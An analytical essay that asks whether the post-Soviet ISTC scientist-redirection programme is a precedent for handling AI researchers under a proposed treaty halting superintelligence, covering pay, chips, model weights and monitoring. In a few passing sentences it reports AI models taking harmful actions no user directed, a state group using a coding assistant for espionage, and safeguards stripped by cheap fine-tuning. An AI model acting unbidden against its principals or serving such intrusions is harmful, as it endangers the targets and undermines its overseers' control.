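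In March 2022, just after invading Ukraine, Russia said that more than 30 American-funded laboratories there were secretly developing biological weapons. President Volodymyr Zelensky denied it. The laboratories were never secret. The Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* points out that the State Department had publicly described the work in April 2020. The Defense Department was helping Ukraine secure dangerous germs in government facilities and detect outbreaks, through the same kind of programme that had paid for locks and fences at Vector.

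Independent bodies have not found evidence for the accusation. In March 2022 the United Nations said it had no information about any breach of the biological weapons treaty by Ukraine or the United States. That November the Security Council rejected a Russian resolution to set up a commission of inquiry. Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*, a Russian newspaper report on Moscow's complaint that its questions remain unanswered, gives both facts. It also explains that an international investigation of such a dispute requires a separate decision.

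The UN statement therefore does not establish that Ukraine complied with the treaty, because nobody had carried out an inspection. The treaty has no routine way to check compliance, which once protected the Soviet Union and now makes it hard for Ukraine to clear itself. In 2020, Russia proposed that the Security Council, where it has a veto, should vote on every UN investigation of alleged chemical or biological attacks, but UN members overwhelmingly rejected the idea.

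Russia's charges about laboratories in Ukraine rest on weaker evidence than Western charges against the Soviet programme did. Western governments could cite senior defectors, the Sverdlovsk outbreak and finally an admission by Russia's own president. Russia has produced no such witness or accident in Ukraine. Its case rests largely on the laboratories having held dangerous germs and received American military money, which is true of many public health laboratories that the Pentagon has helped.

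### The American retreat

In June 2026 Russia's claims got unexpected help from Washington when Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, released material on more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries that had received American money. Her office claimed in *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (ODNI, 2026) that powerful people had covered up the laboratories' existence. It said that some had done gain-of-function research, which alters germs in ways that can make them more dangerous, and that a laboratory in Ukraine had probably held dangerous germs that Russia might seize. It did not say that any of the laboratories had made weapons.

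On 19 June Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, called the released documents further evidence that Kyiv had broken the treaty, according to Feshchuk's report for Russian state television, *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*. Gabbard's announcement contains nothing that supports this claim.

Others thought the release contained little news. The Kyiv Independent described a partly redacted four-page presentation with an inaccurate, AI-generated map of Ukraine. According to Laura Loomer, a conservative American activist who reviewed the slides, several graphics closely resembled material Russian intelligence services had already published. She also said one slide included an American warning that Russia would spread false stories about the laboratories. *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation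 about Ukrainian 'biolabs'* (Raymond, 2026), a fact-check for an Irish news site, called the claims misinformation. Gabbard's concern about safety in a war zone was legitimate, but American officials had raised it before and it had nothing to do with weapons.

By then the United States had begun to pull back from some of this work. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order to end federal funding of gain-of-function research abroad. In January 2026 a presidential order (Federal Register, 2026) listed the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, the ISTC's sister organisation, among the bodies the United States would leave. The ISTC was not on the list.

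*U.S. Withdraws from Nonproliferation Center in Ukraine* (Koblentz, 2026) reported that Russia had relentlessly and baselessly accused the Kyiv centre of supporting weapons work, and that Russian state media were "ecstatic" about the U.S. withdrawal. The centre trains scientists and promotes safe laboratory practice, and it has other international funders, so it may well continue. When it announced the release, Gabbard's office said it would work with other agencies to find out where the laboratories were and which germs they held, and that she had already directed the intelligence services to collect more information on them. American partners used to learn some of this on regular visits.

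## Does the precedent apply to AI researchers?

The ISTC has already come up in proposals for controlling artificial intelligence. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building *superintelligence*, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites the ISTC as a precedent for tracking researchers whom the treaty would put out of work, and for using incentives as well as penalties to keep them away from forbidden projects.

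Soviet bioweapons scientists were poor, their skills were hard to pass on, and the civilian work Western governments offered them was usually safer than their previous work. AI researchers differ on all three counts. They also need much more expensive equipment, and their discoveries reach rivals within months.

### Who wants to hire them

By the late 1990s a senior scientist at a former Soviet weapons institute earned $40 to $80 a month, so a small Western grant made a large difference. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent $1.711 billion on its staff between July and September 2026. Hale (2026) calculates in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that this is about $107,000 per employee per month, nearly two-thirds of it in company stock. The average covers the whole workforce of about 5,300 and includes bonuses, benefits and payroll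 taxes. According to Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado*, a Spanish technology report, the calculation uses the headcount at the end of the quarter. Anthropic was hiring quickly, so the true average was probably somewhat higher.

Pay at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is similar. Its roughly 4,000 employees receive an average of about $1.5 million each in stock on top of salary, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*.

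Iran's recruiters offered former Soviet scientists as much as $5,000 a month, roughly 60 to 125 times a senior scientist's pay. To tempt an average Anthropic employee as strongly, a hostile state would have to offer $80 million to $160 million a year. Only private companies are known to have made offers near that size. Jacobs reports that Meta offered some senior researchers and executives pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with the largest reaching $1 billion. The companies dispute the details. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, notes that OpenAI's chief executive confirmed that Meta was making offers, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus.

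High pay has not kept researchers in one place. 宁明亮Seerning cites a count in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years, though this is partly because the company was growing. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024.

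The market therefore already keeps AI experts in civilian jobs and out of the reach of hostile states, as the ISTC grants were supposed to do for weapons scientists. Scher and colleagues object to the civilian jobs themselves, because they think companies competing to build ever more capable AI could cause human extinction. They note that many experts put the chance at around 10 per cent, though other experts think the danger is much smaller. If Scher and colleagues are even partly right, finding an AI researcher a well-paid job in industry doesn't reduce the risk.

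### Chips and files

A biological weapons programme needed germs, which multiply, and equipment that vaccine makers also buy. Experienced people were often harder to find than either. Building *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, takes far more hardware. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* identifies computing power as the company's largest expense.

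Few companies can supply AI hardware. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, estimated that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A researcher who moved to a country without chips could teach and advise but could not train a frontier model there. An AI expert leaving for a poor and hostile state, the classic fear about Soviet scientists, is therefore less worrying than one joining a rich state with plenty of chips.

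This reassurance has limits, because people smuggle and rent chips. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for an American defence think-tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) mention that Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the essay containing these examples, and that they edited it.

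Better methods also reduce the amount of hardware needed. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and leave those below 10²² unmonitored. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years of research, an unmonitored run of just under 10²² operations could match what had once taken 10²⁴. This is why their draft restricts research as well as chips.

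A finished model is easy to move because its *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training, are stored in a computer file. Running the model also takes far less hardware than training it. Klyman and Piliero argue that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and that others can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Germ samples are easy to copy too, but someone who stole one from Vector would still have needed people who knew what to do with it, whereas much of the skill that went into a model comes with the file.

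### When the civilian product is the danger

Vaccine and weapons projects had much in common but were meant to end in different products. An ISTC collaborator who followed a livestock vaccine project for three years could judge whether the team was really making a vaccine.

General-purpose AI offers no such end point. Klyman and Piliero point out that nuclear power has fairly clear lines between peaceful and military use, because a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade. They find no "narrow capability or 'mode'" that separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. Dodge and Hochberg make the same point with the example of a model that drafts a legal brief and a fraudulent e-mail campaign on the same day.

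In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. The same ability can help a company repair its software or a spy break into it. In November 2025 Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about 30 targets, of which roughly four were breached. The group did not have to convert the tool to a military purpose. Anthropic also told prospective shareholders that its models had misbehaved, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed."

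So a government that persuaded a researcher to leave a military AI laboratory for a commercial one might not have reduced the danger at all. Biology had the same problem to a lesser degree. Obolensk's anthrax paper and Vector's smallpox research were just as ambiguous, and American officials never found a way to resolve the ambiguity. But reviewers could give these hard cases special attention because they were a minority of projects, involving dangerous germs, whereas in AI the hard case is the industry's main product.

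### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues propose to address this problem by classifying research according to what it would make possible. Article VIII of their draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and on improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Work on specific applications is "permitted and encouraged", including drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks. An international technical body would divide the restricted research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited one.

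This seems workable for many projects. A team that predicts which molecules will bind to a protein uses different data from a team building a better general assistant, and its system will not write computer viruses. Reviewers could probably sort most proposals as well as American officials sorted the ISTC's. The draft also gives researchers other work to move into, and pharmaceutical companies already want to hire some of them.

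The difficulty is that methods developed for one application often work for others. The transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, came from Google researchers who in 2017 were mainly trying to improve machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Their draft would apparently have encouraged the team's translation work but prohibited the transformer once the team discovered it.

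Article IX of the draft partly addresses accidental discoveries. It requires each country to set up a secure way to report and contain them, and it allows American and Chinese auditors inside organisations whose work is hard to tell apart from restricted research. But a company might not report a discovery worth billions. Distinguishing restricted research from other work would also do little to prevent misuse of existing models, which the draft mostly leaves in service.

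Redirection would also preserve skills better in AI than it did in biology, because someone who spent ten years training drug-discovery models would still be training models.

Article IX also lists ways to check that researchers had stopped restricted work. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do it, and governments could monitor where those people now worked. Scher and colleagues support each measure with a precedent:

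- The US Energy Department and its nuclear security agency already keep in touch with scientists whose work comes close to secret subjects.
- The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set fines and prison terms for unauthorised disclosure.
- Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may interview staff when they look for undeclared nuclear material.
- Intelligence services that share information often forbid the recipient to pass it on without permission, which could protect what the interviews revealed.

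A footnote suggests that governments might even consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

Scher and colleagues use the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring employment, but it is a poor one because it could track scientists only on the days it paid for. Their proposal would be considerably more intrusive, and closer to the IAEA's interviews. The ISTC is better evidence for their other point, that incentives can complement penalties.

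They also cite Project Overcast, the secret programme through which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for "controlling researchers by simply paying them well". But the United States paid the engineers to keep working on rockets. In the terms of the Soviet case, Overcast was an outflow of expertise arranged by the receiving government. It shows that money and a safe home can win over experts whose state has collapsed, but it offers little evidence on whether experts will accept money to give up the work they do best.

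A government that wanted to watch the technical staff of the leading AI companies would have to track about 5,000 people, by Scher and colleagues' estimate. They counted 2,708 contributors named in six developers' publications and rounded up for companies that name nobody. David Luan, who then ran an Amazon research laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. These figures are close to the ISTC official's 5,000 dangerous senior scientists and Alibek's 100 people who understood a whole weapon. The 5,000 estimate for AI is probably already too low, since Anthropic alone now employs about 5,300 people, though not all of them are technical. It also leaves out a much larger reserve, since about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions have some technical training.

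### Can AI systems learn the skill?

Luan's low figure and researchers' high pay both suggest that frontier training, like weapons work, depends heavily on tacit knowledge. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies pay researchers for the losses they prevent. A failed training run on tens of thousands of chips can waste millions of dollars in electricity and depreciation, so a company will pay a great deal for someone who has learned to prevent one. But researchers change employers often and new teams become productive quickly, so this knowledge seems easier to transfer than the Soviet anthrax process was when it moved to Stepnogorsk.

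AI systems are also taking over part of the work. According to Mint, Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and in the third quarter the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These numbers come from Anthropic, which is selling shares, and the amount of code is a crude measure of research. Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic has also kept hiring, which it would have less reason to do if Claude could replace its researchers.

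Still, the direction is clear, and Anthropic intends to go further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the share prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A biology laboratory could not easily do the same, because its work requires handling living material. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI help made little measurable difference to whether novices finished the main laboratory tasks. AI research mostly happens on computers, where an AI system can run experiments as well as advise on them.

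If Anthropic's plan works, a growing share of its know-how will be in models instead of people. When most of the biotechnologists left Stepnogorsk, the plant lost what they knew. An AI company that lost its researchers would still have a system that could do some of their work, and so would anyone who stole a copy. Grants can redirect only the researchers.

Scher and colleagues anticipated this. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance the field substantially by themselves, but warned that once models could, a treaty would have to control how people ran them as well as how they trained them, which would require more invasive monitoring. The 90 per cent figure doesn't prove that AI has reached that point, but negotiators who started from the 2025 draft today would first have to decide whether it has.

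### Seven months

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so the gap also roughly indicates how far freely available AI lags behind the most advanced models. The match is inexact because the estimate compares countries and a company can keep its best model private.

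The knowledge spreads through published papers and released model weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Tencent and Huawei built the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model into their own services within days or weeks of its release in January 2025, according to Dodge and Hochberg. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and according to Mint these probably included rival laboratories training models this way. That share would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion the company took in during the first nine months of the year.

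Secrecy might slow the spread of AI knowledge, but probably not by much. Toby Ord expects rival AI teams to stay close behind one another even under wartime secrecy, because Soviet spies got through the security around the American atomic bomb project. Hatz (2025) describes his argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology.

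As long as the leading AI companies keep releasing products, a single researcher who emigrates to a country that is behind saves it a few months at most. In biology, knowledge spread slowly enough that one experienced person might have saved a weapons programme years, if the programme was good enough to use their expertise.

### AI as industrial competition

Dodge and Hochberg think the comparison with weapons is mistaken. In their view, AI is a general-purpose capability, like an industrial base, and countries compete for the computing power, chip factories, skilled people and electricity it requires. Arms control works by counting and capping weapons, and they argue that nobody can do this with engineers or model weights. They also argue that China would sign an agreement to slow the United States down while cheating on it. They want Washington to go as fast as possible and to deny chips,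 software and talent to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

On this view, redirection would be a mistake, because an American government that paid its best AI researchers to work on something else would weaken its own side. Governments would still care where researchers went. Dodge and Hochberg list "talent flows" among the things to control, a concern similar to that of officials in the 1990s who worried about Soviet scientists moving abroad. The natural tools would be visas and competitive pay, and companies already provide most of the pay.

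Much of the description is right. Hatz found that most scholars also reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because the technology has so many civilian uses. Klyman and Piliero noted that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, so a treaty between governments would regulate an industry they do not own.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument against inspection is weaker. They say computing time cannot be inspected, but their own policy depends on tracking chips, including those that companies have already sold. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they can track many of the same chips for a treaty. Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility.

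Soviet history gives Dodge and Hochberg their best evidence. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues conclude in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that the Biological Weapons Convention failed to detect the Soviet programme because it had no means of verification. The grants got Americans into Obolensk and Vector after formal inspections had collapsed, but only because the institutes wanted the money. AI companies don't need a government's money, so outsiders would have to offer them something else in return for access. According to thezvi, Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

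### What 745 researchers would cost

Between 1994 and 1999, American-funded ISTC biology projects employed 745 senior weapons scientists. The table shows what it would cost to pay the same number of people at today's AI rates. The British figures cover only 110 employees and come from OpenAI's 2025 accounts, as reported in the Chinese financial news item *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (东方财富网, 2026).

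| Basis | Per person per year | 745 people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all staff costs | $1.29 million | $960 million |
| Anthropic, without stock | $460,000 | $340 million |
| OpenAI, stock only | $1.5 million | $1.1 billion |
| OpenAI in Britain, wages and stock | £2.32 million | £1.7 billion |

Employing 745 people for one year at Anthropic's average would cost more than 110 times the $8.5 million, or about $5,100 per participant, that the United States committed to those projects over six years. Prices have roughly doubled since the 1990s, but adjusting for that barely changes the comparison. At the same rate, the $1.5 billion that the ISTC reports for its whole history would last about 19 months.

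Even these sums leave out much of what AI staff stand to gain. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic has yet to record $26.8 billion in stock awards as an expense, or about $5 million per current employee. According to IBTimes UK, staff also held options worth $98.2 billion on paper in June 2026 and could already exercise about half of them.

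But the figure of 745 comes from the Soviet case, and the figures for AI are different. Paying all 5,000 people in the MIRI estimate at Anthropic's average would cost about $6.5 billion a year. Governments have never spent close to that much on redirection, but it is small compared with the industry's other costs. About half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other capital. A government willing to halt this investment would have little trouble finding the money to pay the researchers.

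### If frontier work stopped

Nobody would need to match today's pay after a halt. 宁明亮Seerning argues that the very high salaries are tied to the position rather than the person. Companies pay them because they fear losing a race, and the premium would shrink if the race ended. Anthropic's stock would presumably fall too, since its price depends on expected growth.

Governments would then be competing with the many jobs that remained legal. Companies could still sell existing models and build specialised ones, so researchers would have a far wider choice of employers than the unemployed Soviet scientists had. If four-fifths of the 5,000 found such work and governments paid the other 1,000 Anthropic's present average without stock, the cost would be about $460 million a year, less than half the estimate for 745 people at full pay.

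Many AI researchers would still see a grant as a loss. An ISTC project multiplied a Russian scientist's income. A grant of $460,000 might only replace an AI researcher's salary, leaving them with stock worth a fraction of its former value. Some would be angry, and they would be looking for work at the same time. Daily Sabah reports that many of Anthropic's computing contracts require payment regardless of use. A company with such contracts might cut staff quickly to meet its bills if its growth stopped.

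A halt would also make researchers more valuable to anyone who wanted to break it. Today a country that is behind can copy published models and train its own on the answers of better ones. If the leaders stopped improving their models, there would soon be nothing new to copy, and a researcher who remembered unpublished methods might be the best remaining source. Finke assumes that a few countries with some ability to develop frontier AI might stay outside an agreement. Paying 150 researchers $10 million a year each would cost one of them $1.5 billion a year, which a rich state could afford, though it would still need the chips. This combination of falling pay at home and a few determined foreign buyers is the closest AI comes to Russia in the 1990s, and redirection grants would make the most sense in that situation.

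Finke warns that if developers expected the halt to expire, they could spend it preparing to expand. They would have good reason to keep their best teams together at their own expense, and government grants would add little. Finke also recommends letting countries withdraw on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre to date took to build. Any government that took this seriously would want a team at home that was ready to restart, so every side would keep its teams together as a matter of policy.

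### A place in a joint project

Some proposals would offer researchers frontier work under international control instead of paying them to leave frontier work. Wasil and colleagues describe plans in which countries would carry out certain kinds of advanced AI development in a joint project focused on safety. Others have suggested a laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for eventually lifting the restrictions they propose.

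A place in such a project would give a researcher things that a grant cannot, including computing power on a scale no individual can buy and the chance to continue the most ambitious work in the field legally, alongside the best people in it. The work and the colleagues might matter more than money, since in Ball and Gerber's survey only Western grants, which brought foreign colleagues as well as pay, were associated with less willingness to work for hostile states. AI researchers who are already rich would probably care even more about the work itself.

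The project would also be easier to monitor than a grant, because every government with staff in the joint laboratory would automatically have the kind of access that the Pentagon once sought by placing American scientists in Russian institutes. Wasil and colleagues add that international bodies often attract members by sharing benefits, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology, and places for a country's scientists could attract members in the same way.

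The drawback of a joint project is that the dangerous work would continue. An ISTC grant was supposed to move a scientist away from weapons, but a joint project would keep the researcher at the frontier and probably improve their skills. Those skills would also spread, because people from many countries would be working side by side, which is the best way to pass on tacit knowledge. Dodge and Hochberg note that some of the people trained under Atoms for Peace, the American policy of sharing civilian nuclear technology after 1953, later worked on their countries' weapons programmes. A joint AI laboratory would face the same risk whenever a member recalled its staff.

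Governments would also have to agree on who got the places. Hatz recounts the failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China might say the same of a project that hired mainly from American companies. Sharing places equally between countries, however, would leave out many of the people the project most needed to employ. A project with a few hundred places could take in the small group Luan had in mind, but several thousand other researchers would still need jobs or grants.
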